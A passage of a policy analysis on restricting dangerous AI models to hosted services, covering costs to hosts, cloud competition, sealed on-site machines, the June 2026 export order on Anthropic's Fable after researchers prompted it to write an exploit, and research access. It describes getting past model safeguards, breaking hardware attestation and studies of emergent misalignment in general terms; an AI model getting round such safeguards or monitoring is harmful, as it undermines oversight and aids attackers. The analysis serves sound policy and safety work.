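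- A host that handles 100 million requests pays 20 cents per request ($20 million ÷ 100 million).

A request that uses 10,000 tokens costs 0.23 cents at the average open-model price in Nagle and Yue's data. With compliance added, the large host would break even at about 0.43 cents and the small host at about 20.23 cents, 47 times as much. The small host would almost certainly stop offering the model.

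Closed developers could easily absorb a $20 million cost. Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, and $20 million is 0.03% of that. The same cost would equal half the revenue of a host with $40 million in sales.

Some safeguards raise prices without favouring large companies. Running a filter on each request, for example, costs every company roughly the same per request.

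Letting small hosts share the work of monitoring misuse would be safer than exempting them from the fixed costs, because criminals would know to use the exempt hosts. If 50 hosts with 100 million requests each paid a single contractor to do the monitoring, and the bill were still $20 million, the cost would fall to 0.4 cents per request. The real bill would be higher because each host would still have to secure its own servers, but the contractor could also spot attacks spread over several hosts.

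### How much businesses rely on open models

In 2025 open models were cheap but not very popular. Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and took about 96% of the revenue. Even after allowing for price and test scores, people used open models 63 to 88% less than closed ones, although this result was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding at about a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue suggest that customers may trust familiar brands, avoid foreign models or find switching troublesome, but they could not tell how much each reason mattered.

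By one estimate, customers across the whole market could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by moving from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and did better on tests. Customers did not actually make these savings, so a cloud-only rule would not have cost them $24.8 billion.

Open models have since become much more popular, at least on OpenRouter. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a blog post by the technology investor Tunguz, puts their share of the platform's tokens at 69.1%, counting only models that he could classify as open or closed. Their share of spending is probably much smaller, because at the average prices of summer 2025, 69.1% of the tokens would bring in only about 22% of the revenue.

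*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also found that closed models tend to be used for high-value tasks and open models for large volumes of cheaper ones. Models priced 10% lower were used only about 0.5 to 0.7% more. If customers care that little about price, a developer protected from competition could raise its prices and keep most of its customers. But the figure is weak evidence of how a customer would respond to a price increase for its usual model, because it comes from comparing different models, and expensive models are often better.

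OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for model use through APIs. Its figures exclude chatbot subscriptions and models that companies run on their own machines. Nagle and Yue also suspect that its users are more willing than most to try open models, because the platform makes switching easy.

#### What Congress found about Chinese models

The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) opened an investigation in April 2026 and obtained documents, written answers and briefings from three American companies, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. They concluded in November that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. They also found that no American open-weight model matches this combination of price and performance.

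IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details of two of the companies, neither of which has paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimates that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

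These are three large companies with good engineers, so they don't show how common such use is across the economy. Chinese models' large share of downloads on Hugging Face doesn't show it either, since a single download can serve millions of requests or none. But the cases do show what businesses want from open weights, and neither summarising a support call nor answering a guest requires a model that can write exploits. A narrow rule would not affect today's versions of these systems. It would affect Airbnb and DoorDash only when they wanted a newer model that was also good at hacking.

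The low prices may not last. The committees report that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, supported by state funds and subsidised computing, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A host that gets a model free can sell it at close to running cost, but whoever paid for the training may eventually want the money back. The chairmen want a national effort to develop American models that companies can download and adapt, which a broad cloud-only rule in the United States would hinder.

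### A cloud market that already worries regulators

A certified-host rule would send business to a market in which regulators already find too little competition. In *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) estimated that Microsoft and AWS each had 30 to 40% of sales of basic cloud infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area in 2024, while Google had 5 to 10%. Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. Fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year, partly because clouds charge "egress fees" to move data out. The CMA calculated that prices 5% above a competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year.

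These barriers would weaken a certified-host rule even if several clouds offered the same model. A bank that keeps its records on AWS could use a cheaper version of the model on another cloud, but would have to pay to move the data and rebuild part of its system. The CMA also found that Microsoft sometimes charges AWS and Google more for its business software than it charges some of its own cloud customers. A company that develops a model and runs a cloud, as Google does, could likewise charge rival hosts more for the model.

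The CMA has since taken only modest action. In March 2026 it announced that Microsoft and Amazon were taking steps on egress fees and on making their services work with other clouds. Its board decided not to open formal investigations into the two companies' cloud infrastructure for now, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records its view in October that more could be done to improve customers' choice. The CMA is also considering special rules for Microsoft's business software and must decide by 13 February 2027.

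On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named AWS and Microsoft's Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the first cloud services to come under that law. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that they have six months to comply. They must let customers move their data continuously to other services and switch between cloud-based software products. The law could make it easier for a customer to leave AWS, but few of its articles were written for cloud services, and the right to move data does not extend to closed models.

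It is less clear how much AI adds to the large clouds' power. In July 2025 the CMA found that AI played only a limited part in customers' choice of cloud, but expected this to change. Less than a year later, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) described AI tools and partnerships as a decisive factor in that choice. The market may have changed quickly, or the two bodies may have read their evidence differently. If the Commission is right, permission to host a popular covered model would help a cloud company win customers for its storage and databases too.

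#### Partnerships between clouds and developers

The large cloud companies would also profit from a developer-only rule, because they have invested in the developers. The US Federal Trade Commission examined three of these deals in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which cites public reports that Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The deals gave the cloud companies equity and rights to some of the revenue. They also required the developers to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services, so part of any extra income from closed models would return to the cloud companies as payment for computing.

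FTC staff warned that deals between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for a developer to change clouds and harder for other developers to get computing power. They also found that the cloud companies could see their partners' confidential information, including customer usage and revenue figures, and might use it to build competing products. Under a certified-host rule, any developer that had to rely on a large cloud company to reach its customers could face the same problem.

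The staff's evidence came from the companies and ends in September 2024, and the staff did not do a formal legal or economic analysis. The investment information is also out of date as a guide to current ownership.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, accuses Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, in which companies get the government to make rules that serve them rather than the public. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) summarizes his accusation that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open models.

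Amodei replied in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. He also wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks.

The exemptions are a good answer to the complaint about compliance costs, because a start-up that spends $5 million on training its own model would not have to pay for the same tests as Anthropic. But the exemptions don't help a start-up that adapts somebody else's frontier model. If the law kept the successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro off download sites, that start-up could be exempt from every duty in the law and still be unable to get the weights.

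Anthropic would have something to gain from such a law. In one week of September 2025, it received about $2.7 million of the $4.3 million that customers spent on models from OpenRouter's ten biggest developers, so it has a lot to lose to cheap substitutes. But a rule that benefits a company can also protect the public. Anthropic has also asked for mandatory tests of its own models, which a company that wanted only protection from competitors would have little reason to do. But Anthropic already runs such tests, so they would cost it little extra, and a company that hosts its models could pass them more easily than one that publishes weights.

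The letter against restricting open weights also weakens Sacks's version of the charge. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed it, although they could follow strict rules as easily as Anthropic. OpenAI and Google sell closed models and would benefit from the loss of open competitors for the same reasons as Anthropic would. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic. If a ban on open weights were an obvious way to make money, these companies would probably not oppose it.

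Their signatures are not strong evidence that a ban would be bad for them, though. Signing a letter is easy, and the Trump administration had been encouraging open models. The signatures also aren't evidence of what Anthropic wants. Most importantly, the large clouds have their own commercial reasons to like open models.

#### Why a large cloud can profit from open models

Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $1.00 to use a closed model. The developer takes 70 cents and the machines cost 25 cents to run, which leaves the cloud company 5 cents. If the customer uses an open model instead, the cloud company might charge 30 cents, pay no fee for the model, and spend the same 25 cents on the machines, which also leaves 5 cents. These figures are invented because the real terms are confidential, but they show that a cloud company can earn as much from a model that costs the customer 70% less.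 If the customer spends some of the savings on more computing, the cloud company earns more than it would from the closed model.

Open models also strengthen Amazon's position with model developers. If Anthropic demanded a larger share of the price, Amazon could steer customers to gpt-oss or to its own open-weight model, Ergo. Customers who adapt an open model on AWS usually keep their data there too, which makes them less likely to leave.

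Large cloud providers therefore have good reason to oppose a developer-only rule, but they could benefit from a certified-host rule that drove out smaller hosts. The letter's signatories defend open weights in general, but the large providers among them might agree less with the small hosts if Congress proposed a certification scheme.

Kahn grants that large companies find rules easier to follow, but he doubts that rules alone will destroy competition. San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is too reassuring for frontier AI, where only a few companies can afford to compete even without regulation, so losing one or two would matter much more than losing a few restaurants.

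Judging a draft law by its text is more useful than judging it by its supporters' motives. A rule that served incumbents would probably include provisions that aren't needed to prevent misuse, such as letting a developer refuse to license a rival host, charging every host the same fee whatever its size, or letting existing hosts skip certification.

### How much smaller the effect of a narrow rule would be

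Nagle and Yue calculated how much more users of open models would have spent in 2025 if those models had not existed and they had switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Spending on OpenRouter would have risen by 1.0 to 3.5% of the platform's revenue, which they extrapolate to between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year for the whole market. If a rule removed only some open models, and these were typical of the rest, the extra spending would be proportionally smaller.

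| What the rule covers | Assumed share of open-model use | Extra spending a year, at 2025 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Only requests for exploits, if developers can separate that ability | 1% | $3.5 million to $12.3 million |
| A few of the strongest models | 10% | $35 million to $123 million |
| Most new general-purpose models | 60% | $210 million to $738 million |

The shares are guesses, but the difference between them matters. Few people ask a model for exploits, so a rule that affected only those requests would barely affect the market. If developers cannot separate exploit writing from programming, the rule covers everything people do with the affected models, and its effect on the market depends on how many models can write exploits. A rule on biological weapons should stay closer to the first row, because that knowledge is easier to separate.

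Even the estimate in the last row may be too low. People used open models much less in 2025 than they do now. The calculation also assumes closed developers would not raise their prices. If they raised them by 5% once their open rivals had gone, spending on OpenRouter would rise by about 4.8% of revenue, more than the highest estimate of the direct cost. A narrow rule would probably avoid most of this increase, because the remaining open models would still compete for ordinary work. Nagle and Yue also did not count the value of fine-tuning open models or learning from them, which they think could be larger than the savings they measured.

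Better estimates would need data that companies do not publish. *Beyond the Binary* notes that few studies have examined the economic effects of open-weight models. Sales figures miss companies like Airbnb and DoorDash, which use open models without paying the developer, and nobody has counted how many businesses run models on their own machines. Hosts have not reported what share of requests involves a dangerous capability or what their safeguards cost. The terms on which developers let clouds sell their models are mostly secret. The effect of open models on the prices of closed ones would be easier to study, since OpenRouter lists prices publicly. A researcher could check whether developers of similar closed models cut their prices or released cheaper versions in the weeks after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.

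## Organisations and countries that need local control

Price matters less to some of the organisations that run models on their own machines. A weapons laboratory cannot send its files to a public cloud, and a government may refuse to rely on software that another government can switch off. A cloud-only rule that allowed sealed machines could work for the laboratory, but it might not satisfy the government, because a sealed machine can be as easy to switch off as a hosted service.

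### Who runs models locally

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its closed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network later that year. American agencies use Anthropic's Claude Gov models, announced in June 2025, in classified environments. Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which develops technology for the country's police and border officers, was early to run Google's Gemini on its own premises, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

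Industrial sites often keep important machines off the internet to protect them from outside attacks. At Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station in California, the operator runs an AI tool on processors inside the plant. The tool helps staff search technical documents and does not control the reactor.

Banks and hospitals want local control mostly to keep confidential data on their own systems. Chinese hospitals began installing DeepSeek's open-weight models on their own servers in early 2025, and HSBC announced that December that it would self-host models from the French developer Mistral. Connectivity is the problem on the International Space Station, where the American contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and Meta installed a version of Meta's open-weight Llama model in 2025 so that astronauts could look up instructions without a link to Earth.

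The law explains fewer of these choices than one might expect.

| Organisation | What the law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| American defence contractor | Keep classified material on systems the government has authorised | Whether that system is its own machine or a classified cloud |
| American nuclear plant | Protect safety and security computers from cyberattack | Where to run a tool that only searches documents |
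| American hospital | Get a contract that binds any cloud company to protect patient data | Whether to use a cloud at all |
| EU bank | Manage the risks from technology suppliers and have an exit plan for critical services | Whether the fallback is a local copy or a second cloud |

Only the first of these duties rules out an ordinary hosted service, and even it allows a classified cloud, where cleared staff run servers that have no connection to the public internet. A rule that let certified hosts serve dangerous models could certify these clouds too. A hospital that runs a model locally usually does so by choice. That choice can still be sensible, because a contract with a cloud company helps a patient only after the data have leaked.

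As with Airbnb and DoorDash, a narrow cloud-only rule would affect these civilian users only when they wanted a newer model that could also write exploits.

A few local users want the dangerous capability itself. A power-grid operator might want to attack a copy of its own control system to find the weak points before somebody else does. The company that makes its equipment could do part of this work by testing the standard software with a hosted model and supplying a patch. But the operator's own settings and network plans would have to stay in-house, because they are what an attacker would most want. Woodward and Rogoyski add that much everyday defence, such as sorting through logs, deciding which patches to install first and reviewing code, does not need a frontier model.

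### How a sealed machine works

Sealed deployment tries to give such an operator a closed model without giving it the weights in usable form. The general design works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and installs them on the customer's machine. The developer keeps the key, and the file is useless without it.
2. The machine starts a confidential virtual machine, which is a sealed-off computer inside the computer. The processor encrypts its memory, so the customer's own administrators see only scrambled data. The graphics processors need similar protection, because they hold the weights while the model runs.
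3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software inside the virtual machine. It signs the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. A server that the developer trusts checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. This check is called remote attestation. If the customer had added a line of code that copied the weights to a disk, the fingerprint would be different and the check would fail.
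5. If the check succeeds, the server sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can open. The model can then answer prompts over the customer's local network.
6. The key expires. To keep running, the machine has to pass the check again and get a new one.

Google sells a product of this type, which protects both the weights and the customer's prompts while the model is running, according to the *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*. The customer buys a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 processors in an exact configuration and gives Google its identification details. A Google technician then installs the software on site. The only model Google Cloud lists for this version is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. The eight processors have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, which is too little to hold Kimi K3's weights, so a model that large would need more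 than one such server.

The machine also needs a constant internet connection, through which it keeps proving that its software is unaltered. If it loses contact with Google for more than 30 minutes, its virtual machines shut down until contact returns. This suits a bank that wants to keep its prompts private, but not an air-gapped power station, or a ship or other site with an unreliable connection.

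Google also offers an air-gapped version, which Cirrascale, a cloud company, began selling in April 2026. An air-gapped machine has no outside connection, so it cannot contact the developer every half hour. Either somebody has to run the check on site and carry in each new licence by hand, or the developer has to issue a licence that lasts for months.

#### Whether the seal holds

The customer keeps the machine in its own building, where this technology is hardest to secure. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they placed a device between the processor and its memory and recovered secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove what software they are running. With such a key, a customer could make altered software look like the approved version. The researchers did not attack Google's product,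 and the attack takes skill, time and full control of the machine. But Intel and AMD do not promise protection against this kind of physical attack, and a spy agency or a well-funded gang could carry it out.

The seal would probably stop a curious employee but not a determined owner, so a developer that sells sealed machines still has to trust its customers, or at least inspect the hardware for signs of tampering.

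### What the provider can no longer see

Sealing a model keeps only some of the controls of a hosted service. The table's second column is based on Google's connected version.

| | Hosted service | Sealed and connected | Sealed and offline | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Provider can change them overnight | Provider can send an update | Stay the same until somebody brings an update | User can remove them |
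| Prompts and answers | Provider can usually record them | Only the customer sees them | Only the customer sees them | Only the user sees them |
| Ending access | Immediate | About half an hour after Google stops responding | When the licence expires | Impossible |
| Copying or retraining the weights | Requires a theft from the provider | Requires breaking the seal | Requires breaking the seal, with more time to try | Anyone can do it |

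The biggest loss is the developer's ability to monitor use. Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign because it could look across accounts and see what the model was doing. On an offline machine, the developer would not know how many prompts the customer sent, how many the filters blocked, or whether an employee had spent a week trying to get past them. If researchers found a new jailbreak, the machine would stay vulnerable until the next visit. The connected version is almost as hard to monitor, because its signal to Google proves which software is running but contains nothing about what people ask it.

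A regulator could restore part of this by requiring the sealed software to keep a log that the customer cannot alter and that an inspector reads on each visit. An inspector who comes every three months would find misuse too late to prevent the first attack, but the log might deter an employee who expected the inspector to read it.

The length of the licence determines how much power the developer keeps. With a 90-day licence, a decision to withdraw the model would take effect after 45 days on average, and after 90 at worst. A one-day licence would protect much better against misuse, but if a single renewal failed to arrive, a power station could lose a tool it relied on.

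A connected sealed machine should satisfy a cloud-only rule if the customer is a vetted organisation that monitors its own staff. The developer can still stop the model, and an identified bank is an unlikely source of attacks. For offline machines, the regulator should probably require a licence for each site, grant it only to operators that have to be isolated, and make inspections a condition. Even this seems too permissive for a model that could help cause a pandemic, since few places both need such a model and have to keep it offline.

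Sealing does not help a government that fears being cut off, because a machine that needs permission from California every half hour depends on California as much as a website does. In June 2026 the United States government showed how quickly such permission could end.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. American and British officials had both reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that officials learned of this through Amazon's chief executive.

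The Commerce Department's order followed on Friday 12 June. It required a licence for foreign users, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer's analysis, *License to model* (2026), puts the notice at 90 minutes, too little time to sort users by nationality. When Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, they also disappeared from the large clouds. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the duty fell on the model's supplier, so customers lost access even if they used the model through another company.

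#### The two accounts of the danger

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. David Sacks, the former AI czar, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that people could get round Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the result gave users a working "cyber weapon".

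Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and the flaws minor. After two weeks of tests with the government and Amazon, its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration exploit. If these results are right, the order took almost no capability away from attackers.

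Some observers suspected a political motive. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, also quotes a security researcher who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition. Neither theory has been proved, and both could be partly right.

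#### How access came back

The US government eased the licence requirement in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a list of trusted partners could use Mythos 5 without a licence. His letter also exempted the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic's foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting on 30 June.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and deal with security risks. Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless programming work. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to the large cloud platforms after that.

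The disruption could have been much worse if the order had covered a model that hospitals and banks had built into their systems over a year. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it. Anthropic's older models kept working, and most people could go back to what they had used the week before.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

American export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence by sending a single company what officials call an "is informed" letter. Just Security notes that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but that the breadth of this letter was unprecedented. Nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to a running model.

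Export law covers both sending technology abroad and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States, which counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The dispute is about what, if anything, is exported when a person in Paris types a question and Fable answers it. Rozenshtein considers three possible answers.

Anthropic's model weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, but they never leave its servers, so a control on them would apply to its foreign engineers and hardly anyone else.

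Some of a model's answers about hacking might fall under export law, which covers information needed to develop or use a controlled item. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that the letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

The order depended on the theory about access to the model, which is the weakest of the three. The department has said in opinions since 2009 that its powers do not cover cloud services, as IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains. In 2016 the department added that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sees an answer but learns nothing about the model's weights.

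The government's best reply is that access can leak part of the technology through distillation. The Harvard essay challenges this with a comparison to the rules on ordinary software. Engineers can reconstruct something like the original source code from object code, but the definition of a deemed export excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code count as a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers count as one.

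The letter had other weaknesses. It restricted foreigners from all countries, but one rule it cited covers military intelligence users in only certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It also cited the department's broader power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, which might have been enough to justify the restriction. On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech sued, arguing among other things that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which an economic sanctions law protects. The government lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have decided whether they were lawful.

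Congress may settle the question. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote use of controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill is aimed mainly at Chinese companies' use of American chips, but IAPS thinks it could also affect how the department treats AI models. The Senate does not appear to have passed it. In November the department issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers. The announcement by its export control bureau, BIS (2026), does not mention access to models.

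A cloud-only rule treats hosted access as safer than handing over a model. China's draft catalogue takes the same view and requires no licence when foreigners use a restricted model online. The June order, however, treated hosted access as equivalent to handing over the model. If that reading survived, an American developer could comply fully with a cloud-only law and still need permission for each foreign customer.

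A sealed machine abroad would be easier to control legally than a website, because the weights would have crossed the border. A bank in Frankfurt that bought one for independence could therefore be in a weaker legal position than a customer of the ordinary service.

### What other governments concluded

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to a hosted frontier model is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw in days. France's president warned publicly that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Kahn (2026) found in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that customers now saw a need for fallbacks, above all in Europe, and that many more American companies were talking about open models.

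Woodward and Rogoyski's comparison with satellite navigation is apt. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis. It never had to do so to its allies, but the possibility was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

Few countries can build their own frontier AI the way the EU built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. According to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier models and produce all 50 of the top-ranked models. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one.

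Smaller countries can afford to run a model that somebody else has trained. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national service covering government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise organisations to use two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. The reserve should be a stored copy with enough machines to run it. A hosted open-weight model is a poor substitute because the host can close the service, as Anthropic had to.

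The United States has a similar policy for its own agencies. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the national security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

#### The limits of a local copy

A stored copy would have kept working through June 2026, but it becomes less useful over time because nobody updates it and attackers move on to better models. Models improved so much over 18 months in Britain's simulated attacks that a defender relying on an 18-month-old copy would face much stronger opponents.

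Governments can also restrict the use of a local copy, even though no provider can switch it off. The restrictions on Chinese open-weight models that the US government considered in July 2026 could have applied to a bank that already had the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore consider open-weight models held in reserve more vulnerable to political decisions than people usually assume. China could also stop publishing its best models.

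A cloud-only rule would deliberately remove part of this reserve. If the United States and China both kept exploit-writing models in the cloud, other countries could still run older and weaker models, but they would depend on one of the two for that capability unless they trained their own model. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability roughly every eight months, so a training run that costs $400 million today might cost about $50 million in two years. A government that trained such a model and kept the weights to itself would still comply with a cloud-only rule. Its model would be two years behind the frontier, which is useful for checking old software but much less useful against a rival with the latest model.

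How much weight to give the June episode is disputed. *The Anthropic episode*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rejects the idea that it was deliberately aimed at Europe, because Americans lost the models too and the focus on foreigners probably came from the only legal tool immediately available. That is a fair reading of the motive, but a hospital in Lyon would have lost access regardless. When the government relaxed the order, it also chose American organisations first.

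### The power to withdraw as a reason for the rule

Supporters of a cloud-only rule can accept nearly all of this and draw the opposite conclusion. They want somebody to be able to stop a dangerous model everywhere within hours, as happened on 12 June. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, no order could have had any effect three days later. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who called the order "cartoonish", speculated that people who fear AI as a threat to humanity might even welcome the order because it could slow development.

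Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that included such a power in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The two sides are describing the same power, and its value depends on how well officials use it. The June order was fast, but on the published evidence it was wrong about the danger, and it was far too broad. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process and of proportionate remedies. As a milder remedy, Anthropic could have sent all requests to find software flaws to a weaker model while it trained the new filter, and everyone else could have kept using Fable. This is possible only with a hosted model, so the episode supports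 hosting more than it supports the order.

A cloud-only law would make each mistaken order more harmful, because users would have no lawful local copy of the restricted capability to fall back on. Lawmakers could reduce that harm by publishing the reasons for a withdrawal, giving notice except in an emergency, and exempting defenders in allied countries. They could also let selected grid operators and national security agencies abroad hold sealed, offline machines with licences of a year or more, which would keep working through a dispute like the one in June.

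Nobody can quickly stop a machine that has such an exemption, so the exemption should depend on how dangerous the capability is. Long licences seem worth the risk for exploit writing, because allied defenders need the capability and attackers are only months behind. Very few users need uninterrupted access to a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, and the power to withdraw that access overnight is worth keeping even if officials sometimes misuse it.

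## Academic and safety research without the weights

Researchers often need to retrain a model or examine its internals, as well as query it. Under a cloud-only rule they could still query a covered model, but they could do the rest only as far as the provider allowed, and most providers currently allow outsiders very little of it. A narrow rule would leave weaker models downloadable, and much research can use those, but some behaviour appears only in the most capable models.

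### What different studies need

Anyone with an account can test what a hosted model does by asking it questions. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Scores differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then showed why such a result is hard to interpret. The original test contained only prime numbers, so a model that had merely switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "not prime" would seem to have lost its ability to identify primes.

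Michaelov and colleagues consider a closed model good enough to show that a task is possible, or to produce solutions that people can check. Explaining a closed model's behaviour is harder because the hosted service may add hidden instructions, filters or a calculator, so a good arithmetic score may not come from the model itself. The service may also hide the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. A doctor can ask a model for its confidence in a diagnosis, but the figure it writes may not match the probability it computed.

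Other studies have to retrain the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. The problem appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models, and mainly in families with more than 200 billion parameters. Because the researchers could save copies of a model during training, they found that it learned its intended task before it started to misbehave. Stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. Closed services don't supply those intermediate copies, so although slower training removed 76.5% of the misalignment there, researchers could not watch it develop.

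Even this kind of access may shrink. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model works inside, needs the most access. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) depended on the open weights of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers found a pattern in the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) that corresponded to honesty. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. When they added the original model's honesty pattern to the fine-tuned model, the honesty score rose to 79.4% and the rate of misaligned answers fell to 24.2%. They concluded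 that the fine-tuning had not changed how the model represents honesty, which its answers alone could not have shown.

In principle, a remote service could run the same experiments that researchers would run on their own copy of the weights. That copy is harder to replace when they want to train the model for weeks by an unusual method, use patient records that cannot leave a hospital, or keep the model so that others can repeat the work in ten years.

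### What researchers asked for

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what a hosted service would have to provide for safety researchers to manage without the weights. They analysed 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers. None of the 19 papers on alignment relied on an API; the researchers used their own organisation's models or open ones. Of the 15 papers that evaluated models, five relied on an API alone. The sample started with papers from five AI companies and research groups, then added papers that cited them, so it probably overstates how many researchers have inside access.

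Seven interviewees who worked mainly at universities said that access largely determined which projects they pursued. One wanted to study how models remember what *x* and *y* stand for in a conversation, but the open models of the time did not do this very well. Eight interviewees complained about missing information. In one published case, a researcher attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method and later learned that the developer had not used it.

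The research API that Bucknall and Trager recommend would:

- tell researchers which model they are using and how its developer trained it
- show the probabilities behind each answer
- keep old versions available
- allow fine-tuning
- include related models of different sizes.

That would be enough for most evaluation studies but not for interpretability researchers, who said they had to inspect and change a model's internals. They disagreed about whether a company could allow this without revealing the model's design. In 2023 the question was not urgent, because most interpretability work used toy models. The steering study used a 70-billion-parameter model, so the need for such access has probably grown.

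### Why questions and answers make weak audits

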